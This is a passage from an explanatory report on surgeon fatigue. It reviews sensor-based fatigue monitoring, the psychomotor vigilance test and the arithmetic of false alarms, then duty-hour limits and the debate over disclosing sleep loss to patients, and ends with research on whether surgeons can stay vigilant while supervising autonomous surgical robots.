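| Psychomotor vigilance test | Reaction times to randomly timed signals | Before operating, or in a longer break |
| Wrist actigraphy | Movement, from which software estimates sleep | On the days and nights beforehand |
| Heart-rate variability | Variation in the time between heartbeats | Throughout the operation |
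| Eye and eyelid measures | Blinks, eyelid closure, pupil size | Throughout, if a camera can see the eyes |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity of the brain, through electrodes on the scalp | Throughout |
| Instrument motion | Speed, path and collisions of the instruments | Throughout, most easily with a robot |

### Sleepiness, workload and stress

Sleepiness is the tendency to fall asleep. Workload is how much a task demands of a person, and stress is the person's response when those demands strain their ability to cope. A surgeon called in at 3 a.m. to repair a torn artery may be sleepy, busy and stressed. Another watching a quiet perfusion at the end of a long day may be just as sleepy but not stressed, and a stress sensor would miss that sleepiness.

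*Surgical paradox* (Iida, Suda and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 pediatric surgeons in Tokyo. On days when they operated, the surgeons had more of the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva than on other workdays, but they were in a better mood. Surgeons who had been on call the previous night, and so were most likely to be tired, had a lower heart-based stress reading before surgery than the others. That result comes from only 12 sessions that followed a night on call, and it was not significant in the analysis that allowed for repeated measurements of the same surgeon.

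High stress readings don't necessarily mean that patients are in danger. Awtry and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Surgeon Stress and Major Surgical Complications*, analysed 793 operations by 38 attending surgeons in the Lyon cohort. Chest monitors recorded the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations in each surgeon's heart rate, which many researchers treat as a measure of stress. A ratio above the surgeon's usual level in the first five minutes of the operation was associated with fewer major complications (adjusted odds ratio 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.98). A hospital that treated a high ratio as a warning sign would therefore have tended to interrupt operations that were less likely to lead to major complications.

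This doesn't show that stress protects patients. The confidence interval almost reaches 1, and the differences in deaths and long intensive care stays were not statistically significant. Walter reports in *Heart surgeons may deliver better outcomes during stressful procedures* that the researchers could not tell whether the important factor was the change in heart rhythm or its cause. A surgeon who concentrates hard from the first incision might have both a higher ratio and better results. Measurements from the first five minutes also don't show how tired the surgeon is five hours later.

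### Ratings and sleep trackers

The simplest way to measure fatigue is to ask surgeons to rate it, for example on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). Researchers often use such scales as the standard for judging other measures, but filling one in interrupts the task, as *Deep Learning-Based Fatigue Monitoring in Natural Environments* points out. People are also unreliable judges of their own sleepiness and ability to perform. A sensor system trained to reproduce such ratings will also reproduce their errors.

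Wrist actigraphy avoids self-assessment, but it measures how a surgeon slept, not how alert they are during an operation. The same loss of sleep affects some people much more than others. In Lyon, irregular sleep was associated with worse patient outcomes, but hours of sleep were not.

### The psychomotor vigilance test

In the standard psychomotor vigilance test (PVT), a person watches a red box on a screen for ten minutes. At random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, a millisecond counter appears in the box, and the person presses a button as quickly as possible. *Maximizing Sensitivity of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) to Sleep Loss* (Basner and Dinges, 2011) defines a lapse as a response that takes 500 milliseconds or more, and a false start as a button press when there is no signal or less than 100 milliseconds after one appears.

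Basner and Dinges recommend reporting the number of lapses and the average response speed, where speed is 1 divided by the response time in seconds. Average response time is a worse measure because a single long lapse can dominate it. Suppose someone responds in 250 milliseconds three times and then takes two seconds. The average time is 688 milliseconds, which isn't close to any of the four. The speeds are 4, 4, 4 and 0.5 per second, and their average is about 3.1, which corresponds to a response time of 320 milliseconds.

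The test detects sleep loss well in laboratory volunteers. Basner and Dinges used data from 31 people who stayed awake for 33 hours and 43 who spent only four hours a night in bed for five nights. For scores based on lapses or speed, the average change was 1.6 to 1.9 times the standard deviation of that change between people after a night without sleep, and 0.9 to 1.2 times after five short nights. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 95% of people score worse after a sleepless night than when rested, and 80% to 90% score worse after five short nights.

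These figures compare each person's average over several tests with their own rested average. A single test would be less reliable, especially for a surgeon whose rested score is unknown.

The full Psychomotor Vigilance Test takes ten minutes, which is also hard to fit into a busy morning. In *Validity and Sensitivity of a Brief Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT-B)*, Basner, Mollicone and Dinges (2011) cut it to three minutes, with signals every 1 to 4 seconds, and lowered the lapse threshold to 355 milliseconds. Before they lowered the threshold, effect sizes were on average 23% smaller than with the full test, which they considered acceptable because the short test took 70% less time. Other researchers found that versions lasting two minutes or less were not sensitive enough.

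A short test can miss fatigue because even severely sleep-deprived people can sometimes perform normally for a few minutes by trying harder. In the napping experiment, for instance, the short sleepers slowed down only after the first ten minutes. A surgeon who wants to keep a case has a strong incentive to make that extra effort.

Clinicians may also need different pass marks from laboratory volunteers. *Positive Effects of Mindfulness-Based Training on Energy Maintenance* describes 36 nurses who took a 20-minute version of the test. Thirteen had so many lapses that the researchers would normally have excluded them. The researchers judged that these nurses were consistently slow rather than occasionally inattentive, so they set a separate threshold for each nurse, averaging 711 milliseconds. A hospital that used the usual laboratory standard might have failed more than a third of this group.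 For surgeons, researchers would also need to show that a particular score predicts errors in the operating room.

### Heart, brain and muscle signals in real operations

Two studies from 2026 came close to live monitoring, but both tried to detect stress, not fatigue.

In *HRV-Based Surrogate Classification in Surgical Environments Using Personalised Labelling and Sequence Modelling*, Almuhini, Ahanathapillai and colleagues (2026) recorded the heartbeats of seven consultant surgeons during 27 bowel operations. They trained a model on six of the surgeons and tested it on the seventh, repeating this until they had tested it on each surgeon. This is a demanding test because heart signals vary so much between people that a model can work well on the surgeons it was trained on and fail on a new one.

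The best model had an average F1 score of 0.83 on surgeons who were not in its training data. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of stressed minutes the model identified with the share of its "stressed" predictions that were correct. But 69% of the minutes were labeled "stressed", so a model that predicted "stressed" for every minute would score about 0.81 on the pooled data.

The labels are a bigger problem. Almuhini and colleagues counted a minute as stressed if the surgeon's heart-rate variability was below that surgeon's average before the operation. The model then predicted this label from statistics of the same heart signal, so its score measures how well it reproduced the labelling rule. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent measure of stress.

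Wei, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal physiological correlates of surgeon stress in live robot-assisted surgery*, recorded brain, heart and muscle signals from seven senior urologists in Japan, each during one robotic operation. Within five days, the surgeons watched the video, marked moments when their stress had changed and rated each from 0 to 9, which produced 151 rated three-minute recordings. At more stressful moments, the surgeons' hearts beat faster and more evenly, their upper trapezius muscles were more active, and their EEG contained more fast activity relative to slower alpha waves.

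Given two moments from the same surgeon, Wei and colleagues' model identified the more stressful one 71% of the time (confidence interval 66% to 75%), where guessing would give 50%. But they calculated this figure from the same data used to build the model. They also rebuilt the model seven times, leaving out one surgeon each time, and the four associations kept the same direction. They did not report how well the rebuilt models ranked the moments of the surgeon left out. When they removed overlapping recordings, only 72 recordings remained and none of the associations was statistically significant.

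Heart signals may not distinguish stress from sleepiness. In *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors*, Wang, Ayas and colleagues (2025) analysed four drowsy-driving datasets and found that a more stable heart rate was associated with drowsiness. Wei and colleagues found that more even heartbeats were associated with stress in surgeons. The two studies may have measured slightly different things, but a monitor relying on a steady heartbeat could easily confuse a sleepy surgeon with a stressed one. Wang and colleagues found that shallower breathing and lower skin conductance were also associated with drowsiness, so adding those signals might help tell the two states apart.

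### Eyes, brain waves and instruments

*A System for Surgeon Fatigue Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (Paul and Pandya, 2025) describes a monitor for the da Vinci robot that tracks blink rate, instrument collisions and how much of the workspace the surgeon uses, and warns the surgeon immediately if these suggest fatigue. Paul and Pandya tested it with simulated signs of fatigue, such as reduced blinking and abrupt movements. The test shows that the software can detect those signs, but not that the signs distinguish tired surgeons from rested ones.

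The review *Artificial intelligence in microsurgery and supermicrosurgery training within plastic surgery* reports that pupil size was a reliable sign of workload and skill, while blink rate contributed less, so blinking may not be the best eye measure. Driver monitors often track how long the eyelids stay nearly closed, which is a more direct sign of sleepiness. A surgeon's magnifying glasses or the viewer of a closed console could block a camera's view of the eyes.

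EEG is the most direct way to monitor the brain. Sebastiani and colleagues identified EEG patterns in 13 students taking the PVT, then used those patterns to distinguish levels of vigilance in professional air traffic controllers with up to 84% accuracy. Two electrodes worked almost as well as the larger set, which would make the method more practical in an operating room. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Cross-Subject Band-Power Complexity Metric for Detecting Mental Fatigue Through EEG* that EEG fatigue detectors usually need calibrating for each person and depend on unreliable labels. Nobody appears to have shown that such a detector can recognise sleepiness in a surgeon it has not been calibrated for.

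Instrument motion is easy to collect because a surgical robot already tracks its own arms. Carciumaru, Tang and colleagues reviewed 84 studies that applied machine learning to surgical movements. The most common aim was to assess skill, and two thirds of the procedures were bench-top tasks. *Dataset and Analysis of Long-Term Skill Acquisition in Robot-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2025) is more relevant to fatigue because it includes 972 robotic trials by 18 residents at different points in their shifts, but its results only hint at an effect. In a real operation, the surgeon's movements also change from hour to hour because the task changes.

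*Localized Muscular Fatigue in Robotic-Assisted Laparoscopic Surgery* reports very accurate predictions of muscle fatigue in eight surgeons on simulator tasks. That accuracy may be misleading, because records from all 25 sessions appeared in both the training data and the test data, so the model was tested only on surgeons it had been trained on. Muscle fatigue is also different from sleepiness.

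### How often would an alarm be wrong?

As with anesthesia alarms, even a fairly accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms if dangerously tired surgeons are uncommon. Suppose a hospital monitors 1,000 operating sessions, and the surgeon is dangerously tired in 5% of them. The detector recognises 80% of the dangerously tired surgeons (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of the others (its specificity). It would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

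| Surgeon's state | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerously tired | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not dangerously tired | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All sessions | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alarms, 95 (about 70%) are false. The detector also misses 10 of the 50 dangerously tired surgeons. These figures are assumptions, and no detector has been shown to perform this well on surgeons.

A hospital could reduce the proportion of alarms that are false by testing only surgeons who had worked during the night. If 30% of them were dangerously tired, the same detector would be wrong in only 23% of its alarms. Continuous monitoring would make false alarms more likely, because each reading could trigger one. If the detector took one independent reading an hour during a nine-hour operation, 61% of surgeons who were fit to operate would trigger at least one alarm. Successive readings from the same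 person would probably be related, so the true figure would be lower, but surgeons might still learn to ignore the alarms, as some endoscopists did with polyp-detection software.

### What could a reading trigger?

Whether 95 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the hospital responds to them. If each led to a two-minute break, the breaks would add up to just over three hours across 1,000 sessions. If each led to a change of surgeon, 95 patients would face the risks of a handover unnecessarily. A hospital could instead use the first alarm to prompt a second, independent test at a safe moment. If that test were equally accurate, only about 23% of surgeons who failed both would be fit to operate, but the two tests together would miss 18 of the 50 who were dangerously tired.

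Most researchers propose mild responses. *Multi-method characterization of neurophysiological and biological stress responses in surgical teams* suggests that live stress readings could prompt a microbreak or a change in how the team communicates. Wei and colleagues suggest using them to limit distractions or choose when to give a brief team update. They see a more immediate use for them in evaluating how robotic surgery is set up, including the console design and how the team divides work.

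Measurements during surgery could also trigger help from a robot. In *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*, Barragan, Yang and colleagues (2022) used EEG and eye tracking to estimate mental workload, with about 80% accuracy in simulated tasks. When workload was high, a robotic arm began suctioning blood automatically. Ten users finished a task in 334 seconds with this help, compared with 486 seconds when they controlled the suction themselves, and they found the task less demanding with the help. But the researchers did not test automatic suction that did not use the brain signals, so the signals may not have contributed to the improvement. The system also responded only when workload was high, so it might not help a surgeon who was drowsy during a quiet phase.

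Some hospitals take measurements away from the operating table. Glasgow's *Pilot Program Uses Data, Coaching, to Address Trauma Surgeon Burnout* describes an eight-week pilot at the University of Colorado in which trauma surgeons and other clinicians wear sensors and work with a coach to improve their sleep and recovery. Mitchell Cohen, the surgeon who leads it, presents it as a way to perform better, like an athlete's training, rather than as an admission of weakness. Presenting it this way may make surgeons more willing to take part. A wrong reading also does little harm if it leads only to a conversation with a coach.

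Using readings to decide who operates would raise harder questions about privacy and liability, which the researchers in these studies did not ask surgeons about. Wang and colleagues suggest that body sensors can protect privacy better than cameras. Wei and colleagues let surgeons withdraw at any time, removed their names from the data and encrypted it. But a hospital would need to know which surgeon had triggered a live alarm to act on it. If it kept a record of the alarm, a patient's lawyer might later ask why the surgeon had carried on, even though most such alarms could be false.

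## Should tired surgeons have to tell patients or stop operating?

Hospitals have a stronger case for not scheduling a surgeon's planned operations the morning after a busy night on call than for requiring tired surgeons to have each patient sign a new consent form. Both cases rest mainly on laboratory evidence about sleep loss, because patients whose surgeons worked the night before have fared about as well on average as other patients. No hospital appears to have published a test of either policy.

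### Limits on surgeons' hours

In the United States, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits residency programmes, limits how long residents can work. Its *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) sets a maximum of 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, and 24 hours in a row. Residents may stay for up to four more hours to hand over patients or for teaching, but can't take on new patients in that time. After 24 hours on call in the hospital, they must have at least 14 hours off. Programmes must also let residents who are too fatigued to work stay away "without fear of negative consequences".

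These protections may soon become slightly weaker. A draft revision, ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) Tracked Changes Copy* (2026), would shorten the rest period after a 24-hour call to 12 hours. It would also merge the promise of no negative consequences into a general requirement for a policy on absences, whose wording doesn't mention penalties. ACGME (2026) set a comment deadline of 23 October 2026.

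The ACGME limited first-year residents to 16 hours in a row in 2011, then went back to 24 in 2017 (Weaver, Barger and colleagues, 2023, *Public opinion of resident physician work hours in 2022*). Two studies had found no change in deaths or complications when first-year residents worked shorter hours, though Weaver and colleagues consider those studies too small.

American attending surgeons have no general limit on their working hours, though the ACGME requires residency programmes to teach them about their duty to be rested. KFF Health News' *Rest Assured, Surgeons’ Late-Night Work Doesn’t Cause Patients Harm, Study Says* cites a 2009 survey in which only 55 of 136 surgeons kept to 30 continuous hours or fewer. Nobody routinely collects data on attending surgeons' hours, so it is hard to tell whether this has changed.

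The European Working Time Directive limits work to 48 hours a week and 13 hours a shift, and it covers employed attending surgeons as well as residents. But countries can let individual workers opt out of the weekly limit, and hospitals can delay a rest period if they make up the rest afterwards. Long on-call shifts therefore remain legal in parts of Europe.

### Why surgeons aren't pilots

Commercial aviation has limited working hours since 1940 (Businger and Kaderli, 2014, *Different Views about Work-Hour Limitations in Medicine*). According to the Flight Safety Foundation, American rules allow a flight duty period of 9 to 14 hours, depending partly on when it begins. The limit is nine hours for pilots who report between midnight and 4 a.m. Residents' 24-hour limit is the same whenever the shift starts, although the body clock makes some hours much harder than others.

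The comparison with pilots works best for planned operations, which a hospital can schedule much as an airline schedules flights. It fails for emergencies, because a bleeding patient can't wait for a rested surgeon if none is available. Pilots are also easier to replace. An airline can call in any reserve pilot qualified on the aircraft, whereas a patient may have chosen a surgeon for a rare skill. A long operation can also overrun by hours, and by then changing surgeons may be riskier than carrying on.

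### The case for telling patients

Nurok, Czeisler and Lehmann (2010) begin *Sleep Deprivation, Elective Surgical Procedures, and Informed Consent* with a surgeon who answers a call at 11 p.m., removes part of a patient's bowel during the night and is due to perform a planned operation at 9 a.m. They argue that hospitals' common defense of long shifts, that a tired doctor who knows the patient is better than a rested stranger, can't justify starting a planned operation on a different patient.

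They also argue that the surgeon shouldn't make the decision alone, because sleep-deprived people are poor judges of their own impairment. In *Should sleep-deprived surgeons inform patients of their condition*, Nurok compares relying on the surgeon's judgment to a bartender asking drunk customers whether they can drive home safely.

Under the proposal, the surgeon would tell the patient about the lack of sleep and the added risk. The patient could then go ahead, postpone or ask for another surgeon. A patient who went ahead would consent in writing that day, in front of a witness. Nurok and colleagues concede that this could burden patients and damage their relationship with the surgeon. They would prefer hospitals to prohibit planned operations by acutely sleep-deprived surgeons and anesthesiologists, and to give the affected patients priority for a new date. They intend fresh consent to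 be used until hospitals take on that responsibility.

Czeisler sets out the legal argument in a 2013 debate with the surgeon Carlos Pellegrini, *Should Sleep-Deprived Surgeons Be Prohibited From Operating Without Patients’ Consent?* (Czeisler, Pellegrini and Sade). He argues that surgeons in most jurisdictions must disclose any risk that a reasonable patient would consider important, whether or not other surgeons would. He limits the duty to planned surgery because the law generally allows emergency surgery without consent.

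A disclosure rule also needs a threshold. Model legislation endorsed by the Sleep Research Society would apply to physicians who had been awake for 22 of the previous 24 hours. This threshold is easy to check and doesn't require surgeons to judge their own fatigue, but it would miss many tired surgeons. A surgeon called in at 2 a.m. after three hours' sleep would have been awake for 21 of the 24 hours before an 8 a.m. operation and would not have to tell the patient. Nor would a surgeon who had slept five hours a night for a week.

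### The surgeons' reply

Three leaders of the American College of Surgeons, including Pellegrini, answered the 2010 article in a letter. They agreed that sleep loss could be a problem but objected that mandatory disclosure would remove the "judgmental latitude" surgeons need to assess their own fitness. According to *There's the rub*, they proposed instead to educate surgeons about fatigue and let them decide whether to inform the patient, reschedule or ask for help.

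In the later debate, Pellegrini adds that it is inhumane to ask patients to choose between a tired surgeon they trust and a stranger just before an operation, when they are most vulnerable. He also asks where disclosure would end, since a sick child, money worries or a failing marriage can disturb a surgeon's concentration too. He argues that if lost sleep clearly endangered patients, the hospital should forbid the operation even if the patient consented. Airlines follow rules that keep tired crews from flying, rather than asking passengers for consent.

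The weakest part of this reply is that it relies on surgeons to assess themselves. Tiredness distorts that assessment, and a surgeon who cancels may also lose income or lose the case to a colleague. Education might help surgeons plan their sleep, but it is less likely to make their judgement reliable at 7 a.m. after a night of operating.

Pellegrini's objection about forbidding the operation is stronger, at least when the risk is large. Consent makes more sense when the risk is small or uncertain, because a delay is much harder on some patients than on others. One may be happy to come back next Tuesday, while another has arranged a month off work and a relative to look after the children.

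### What do patients say they want?

In *US public opinion regarding proposed limits on resident physician work hours*, a telephone survey of 1,200 American adults, 81% thought patients should be told if a resident treating them had been working for more than 24 hours, and 80% said they would want a different doctor if they were told. Nurok and colleagues use the 80% figure in their argument about attending surgeons, although the question was about residents.

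Czeisler cites a more relevant poll, which asked about a doctor who was about to operate after 24 hours on duty. In that poll, 86% said they would be very or somewhat likely to feel anxious about their safety, and 70% to ask for a different surgeon.

Opposition to long shifts is probably less universal than headlines suggest. Weaver and colleagues surveyed 4,763 American adults in 2022 and report that 97% believed residents should not work 24-hour shifts, but this figure includes the 13% who answered "don't know". When asked directly about the policy that allows residents to work up to 28 hours in a row, 57% disagreed and 15% agreed.

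Survey respondents can also ask for a different surgeon without giving anything up, and no survey here included patients who were about to have an operation. A surgeon writing in The Hospitalist describes being asked about sleep by a patient who had already consulted two other surgeons. Switching to whoever is free that morning would be a real loss for someone who has searched that carefully.

People also seem to overestimate the danger. In the poll Czeisler cites, 60% thought the operation would be unlikely to go well. The study by Rothschild and colleagues produced some of the least favourable results for tired surgeons, yet even there about 94% of procedures after short nights had no complication. This supports the surgeons' claim that disclosure could alarm patients without informing them, at least if patients are told only that the surgeon was up all night.

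### Does a null average result remove the duty to disclose?

Patients do about as well on average after a surgeon's night work, but that doesn't by itself remove the duty to tell them. Czeisler argues that the test is what a reasonable patient would want to know, even if the science is unsettled. But a reasonable patient would presumably also want to know the research results, which the polls apparently didn't give respondents. Some people who would reject a tired surgeon might change their minds if they knew those results.

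The average is less informative about the surgeons the proposals concern, those who hardly slept. Such a surgeon could still briefly summarise the large American study for a patient. About six in 100 operations led to death or a major complication. The researchers did not find a higher rate after surgeons had operated for most of the night, but they could not rule out one more case per 100 operations. The surgeon would have to adjust the figure of six in 100 for the patient's own operation, since many planned procedures are much safer.

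Nurok and colleagues cite a far more frightening figure, an 83% higher risk of complications when surgeons had less than six hours available for sleep, based on the study by Rothschild and colleagues. That study's comparison of short and longer nights probably overstates the effect, so a consent form that quoted the 83% would mislead patients.

The null result doesn't prove that surgeons judge their own fitness well, either. But if the result is partly due to surgeons' freedom to postpone risky cases, hospitals should protect that freedom.

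On balance, compulsory written consent on the morning of surgery seems hard to justify. Robert Sade, the physician who introduced and closed the 2013 debate, similarly called it "too blunt an instrument". But a patient who asks how the surgeon slept should get a truthful answer, and a surgeon who has been up nearly all night has good reason to say so without being asked. Surgeons could raise the subject weeks earlier, at the first consultation, by asking whether the patient would rather wait or see a colleague if the surgeon has a bad night. This would avoid much of the pressure Pellegrini objects to.

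### Keeping planned surgery off the morning after call

The two sides agree more about hospitals' responsibilities than about consent. Nurok and colleagues want every hospital with busy on-call work to keep surgeons from scheduling planned operations for the day after they are on call, as some hospitals already do. Pellegrini also thinks surgeons should have no planned cases after a demanding call. Both would be more flexible where surgeons are rarely called in, as in some rural areas.

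The benefit to patients is probably small. In the American study, 13,098 operations followed night work. If moving them all to another day had removed any added risk, it would have prevented about three deaths or major complications by the study's best estimate, or about 67 at the upper end of its confidence interval. Even 67 is roughly six a year across the study's 20 institutions.

The operating time lost to a ban on planned operations the day after a night on call depends on the size of the group and how it plans its work. If ten surgeons shared the nights equally and would otherwise all operate every weekday, they would lose a tenth of their planned operating time. Three surgeons would lose a third. But surgeons who operate only two or three days a week could take call before their clinic days and might lose very little. According to *There's the rub*, hospitals often drew up on-call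 rosters without checking the schedule of planned operations, so better coordination might prevent many clashes.

Applying aviation's rules to every doctor would cost far more than applying them to pilots. Payette, Chatterjee and Weeks (2009), in *Cost and workforce implications*, estimated that doing so for practising American physicians would cost $80.4 billion a year and require 71% more physicians. ISHN's *FAA issues new rules to prevent pilot fatigue* (2011) puts the cost of new rest rules for passenger airline pilots at $297 million. The physician estimate comes from a national model and covers all of physicians' work, so it is a poor guide to the cost of moving some planned operations.

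### Backup surgeons and the right to postpone

Some surgeons will still be tired when a planned morning operation is due, for example after an emergency. A backup surgeon could take over before the operation begins, with time to read the notes and meet the patient. This is probably safer than handing over halfway through. But the hospital has to pay someone to be available, and a small hospital may have nobody with the right skills.

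Postponing an operation also has drawbacks. Nurok and colleagues point out that the patient has prepared for that day, the surgeon loses income and privacy, and the hospital is left with an idle operating room. The ACGME rule explicitly protects residents from negative consequences if they are too tired to work, but it doesn't extend that protection to attending surgeons. A hospital could offer them similar protection by paying them for cancelled operations and giving each patient the next suitable slot.

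Patients may accept a postponement more easily if they are told the reason. In *Patient perspectives on health care models in cardiac surgery*, patients whose operations were postponed at short notice were more understanding when they knew why, such as an emergency or a strike. Many would probably also understand if their surgeon had spent the night operating on someone else. But waiting can be dangerous for some patients, since many planned operations are for cancer or heart disease.

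### The 2025 proposal

Le and colleagues want the World Health Organization, national governments and hospitals to agree on standard guidelines for surgeon fatigue. Under their proposal, surgeons would have at least 11 hours between duties and enough time for six hours' sleep before a planned operation. Hospitals would monitor sleep loss with questionnaires or wearable devices, keep backup rosters and postpone planned operations when a surgeon exceeded a fatigue threshold. Hospitals would also tell patients if the surgeon was significantly sleep-deprived.

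The six-hour requirement is reasonable as a precaution, but Le and colleagues overstate the evidence for it. They write that surgeons who sleep less than six hours are 2.7 times as likely to have complications, and that sleep-deprived surgeons who get at least six hours still face a 170% higher risk. These are the same figure, since a 170% increase is 2.7 times the risk. Czeisler, whom they cite, reports that figure for surgeons with *less* than six hours available for sleep. No fatigue test is accurate enough to enforce the proposed threshold, so a limit based on hours worked or time available for sleep would be more practical.

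Le and colleagues expect resistance from senior surgeons and staff shortages in poorer countries, and they suggest starting with pilot programmes at high-volume hospitals. A group of hospitals could ban surgeons from doing planned operations after being on call, with each department starting on a randomly chosen date. Comparing departments before and after the change would show how much extra sleep surgeons got, how many operations the hospitals cancelled, how long patients waited and what the policy cost. Any difference in deaths or major complications would probably be too small to detect.

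## Can a surgeon stay alert while a robot operates autonomously?

No published experiment appears to have tested how long a surgeon can stay alert while a robot operates autonomously. Research on drivers and people in other monitoring jobs suggests that surgeons would miss some rare problems and respond slowly to others. A watching surgeon is therefore unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main protection against a robot's mistakes. Robots that stop and signal for help are more promising, but the evidence for them comes from short experiments on animal tissue.

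### Levels of autonomy

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) reviewed 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by the end of 2023. They sorted the robots into five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | da Vinci |
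| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 | AquaBeam |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the individual patient and carries it out once the surgeon approves | 3 | TSolution One |
| 4 and 5. High and full autonomy | Makes its own decisions during surgery | 0 | None |

A robot's autonomy level doesn't show how much the surgeon has to watch it. Level 2 includes both the AquaBeam, which cuts tissue automatically, and the Senhance, whose automation mainly controls the camera while the surgeon operates.

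### Robots that already leave the surgeon watching

The TSolution One robot prepares bone for a hip or knee replacement. Its software designs a plan to fit the patient's anatomy, and the robot then mills the bone by itself. The surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor, and can halt the robot with a stop button. Bone keeps its shape, so the plan stays accurate as long as the leg doesn't move.

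The AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. The surgeon uses an ultrasound image to mark the tissue to be removed, then watches the cutting on live ultrasound while holding down a foot pedal. Releasing the pedal stops the jet. In the device's main randomised trial, the cutting took only about four minutes on average.

These devices are weak evidence of how well surgeons would stay alert during long autonomous operations. The surgeon has just approved the plan and knows where the tool should go next, and the waterjet finishes before attention has had much time to fade. A surgeon supervising an hour of dissection would have to follow soft tissue that stretches, bleeds and looks different in every patient.

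### How far has autonomous soft-tissue surgery come?

In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had joined sections of bowel in live pigs under human supervision. That year, Knowable Magazine described a future in which a surgeon might only "approve the plan, then watch it go". In 2025, another Johns Hopkins team reported that a robot had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders without human help. The organs came from dead pigs, so the robot did not have to handle bleeding or breathing.

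Cockerill (2026), in *World First*, reports that humanoid robots controlled by surgeons removed gallbladders from live pigs, so the operations were not autonomous. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) covers the same experiment.

Research on supervised autonomy is still at an early stage. *Surgical awareness and autonomy in robot-assisted surgery*, a November 2026 editorial by Penza, Koskinopoulou and colleagues, describes a robot for implanting heart valves. Its developers tested remote control in animals but AI-guided positioning only in a physical model. The editorial also describes a comparison of methods for matching a scan of an organ to the surgeon's live view. The methods worked well when the organ kept its shape but lost accuracy when it deformed more.

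### Has anyone tested surgeons directly?

Researchers have paid little attention to how autonomy affects the surgeon. For *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), Colan, Davila and colleagues read 96 articles on autonomous surgical assistants in full and excluded 41 because they did not report on human factors. The 32 studies they kept measured things like workload and completion time. In these studies the surgeon operated while the robot helped, usually by moving the camera, so they don't show what happens to a surgeon who only watches.

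One experiment came closer by deliberately distracting people. In *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human-Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement* (2024), participants drilled a three-centimetre hole in artificial bone. Either the robot or the participant had full control, or they shared it depending on the participant's visual attention. For 20 seconds, participants did mental arithmetic on another screen. The experiment could show how a robot responds when a person is briefly distracted, but not whether a surgeon's attention would fade during an hour of watching.

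### What long watches do to attention

The classic experiment on vigilance dates from the 1940s, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines on long patrols. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours, one small step each second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened twelve times in each half hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and 26% in the second, and only slightly more after that.

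Later research has often found a similar decline. Sebastiani and colleagues cite a study in which detection fell by 15% during a monotonous 30-minute task. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people could not sustain efficient attention for hours.

Researchers still disagree about whether overload or underload causes this decline. Those who favour overload point out that volunteers find vigilance tasks stressful, and that detection falls faster when there are more events to check. Those who favour underload point to mind wandering. The answer matters for surgery because an overloaded surgeon would need a rest, whereas an underloaded one would need something to do.

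A recent experiment suggests that both may be involved. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026), Ficarella, Maille and colleagues had 12 volunteers supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. Whenever the autopilot made a significant change to the flight, the volunteers had to decide whether the change followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart.

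Volunteers responded more slowly after longer waits, and the results imply a difference of about a quarter of a second between the shortest and longest waits. They also moved their eyes less during long waits, which is consistent with mind wandering, though they may simply have been less ready to press a key.

Over the 90 minutes, volunteers blinked more often and for longer, which suggests that they were becoming less alert. But their responses did not slow down, and they judged about 90% of the changes correctly throughout.

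This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the analysis left out changes the volunteers didn't respond to. According to the paper, these were about 10% of the total, although its own counts imply closer to 16%. These misses may reflect the worst lapses of attention. The volunteers also had a break halfway through and had to make a decision about every 35 seconds, whereas a surgeon might watch a good robot for hours without having to do anything.

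### Trusting a reliable robot

As a robot becomes more reliable, the person supervising it has less reason to expect a failure. Psychologists call it "complacency" when people monitor a machine too little because it usually works. Research cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* found complacency in experts as well as novices, and more of it with highly reliable systems. In one study, people noticed more of a system's failures when it failed more often. But even when it was unreliable, they noticed fewer errors than people doing the task manually.

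*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports that people's minds wandered while they supervised automation, regardless of how reliable it was. Complacency therefore doesn't fully explain mind wandering, and warning surgeons that a robot is fallible might make them trust it less without keeping their minds on the task.

Supervising could also erode the skills that surgeons need to take over. In *The digital scalpel*, O'Keeffe (2026) warns that surgeons who rely heavily on automation could lose manual skill and awareness, as some pilots have. This may already be happening in colonoscopy, where research has linked regular use of AI with lower adenoma detection when endoscopists work without it.

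### Taking back control

Takeover times in automated driving can vary widely. The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* describes a simulator study of 26 drivers travelling at 70 mph. When prompted to take over in ordinary conditions, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. They were not in danger, so the slowest may have been taking their time.

Drivers respond faster in an emergency, but not always well. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) turned a da Vinci console into a driving simulator. Fifteen drivers typed a text message with their heads outside the viewer while the car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds. An alarm then sounded because a pedestrian was, or seemed to be, about to step into the road.

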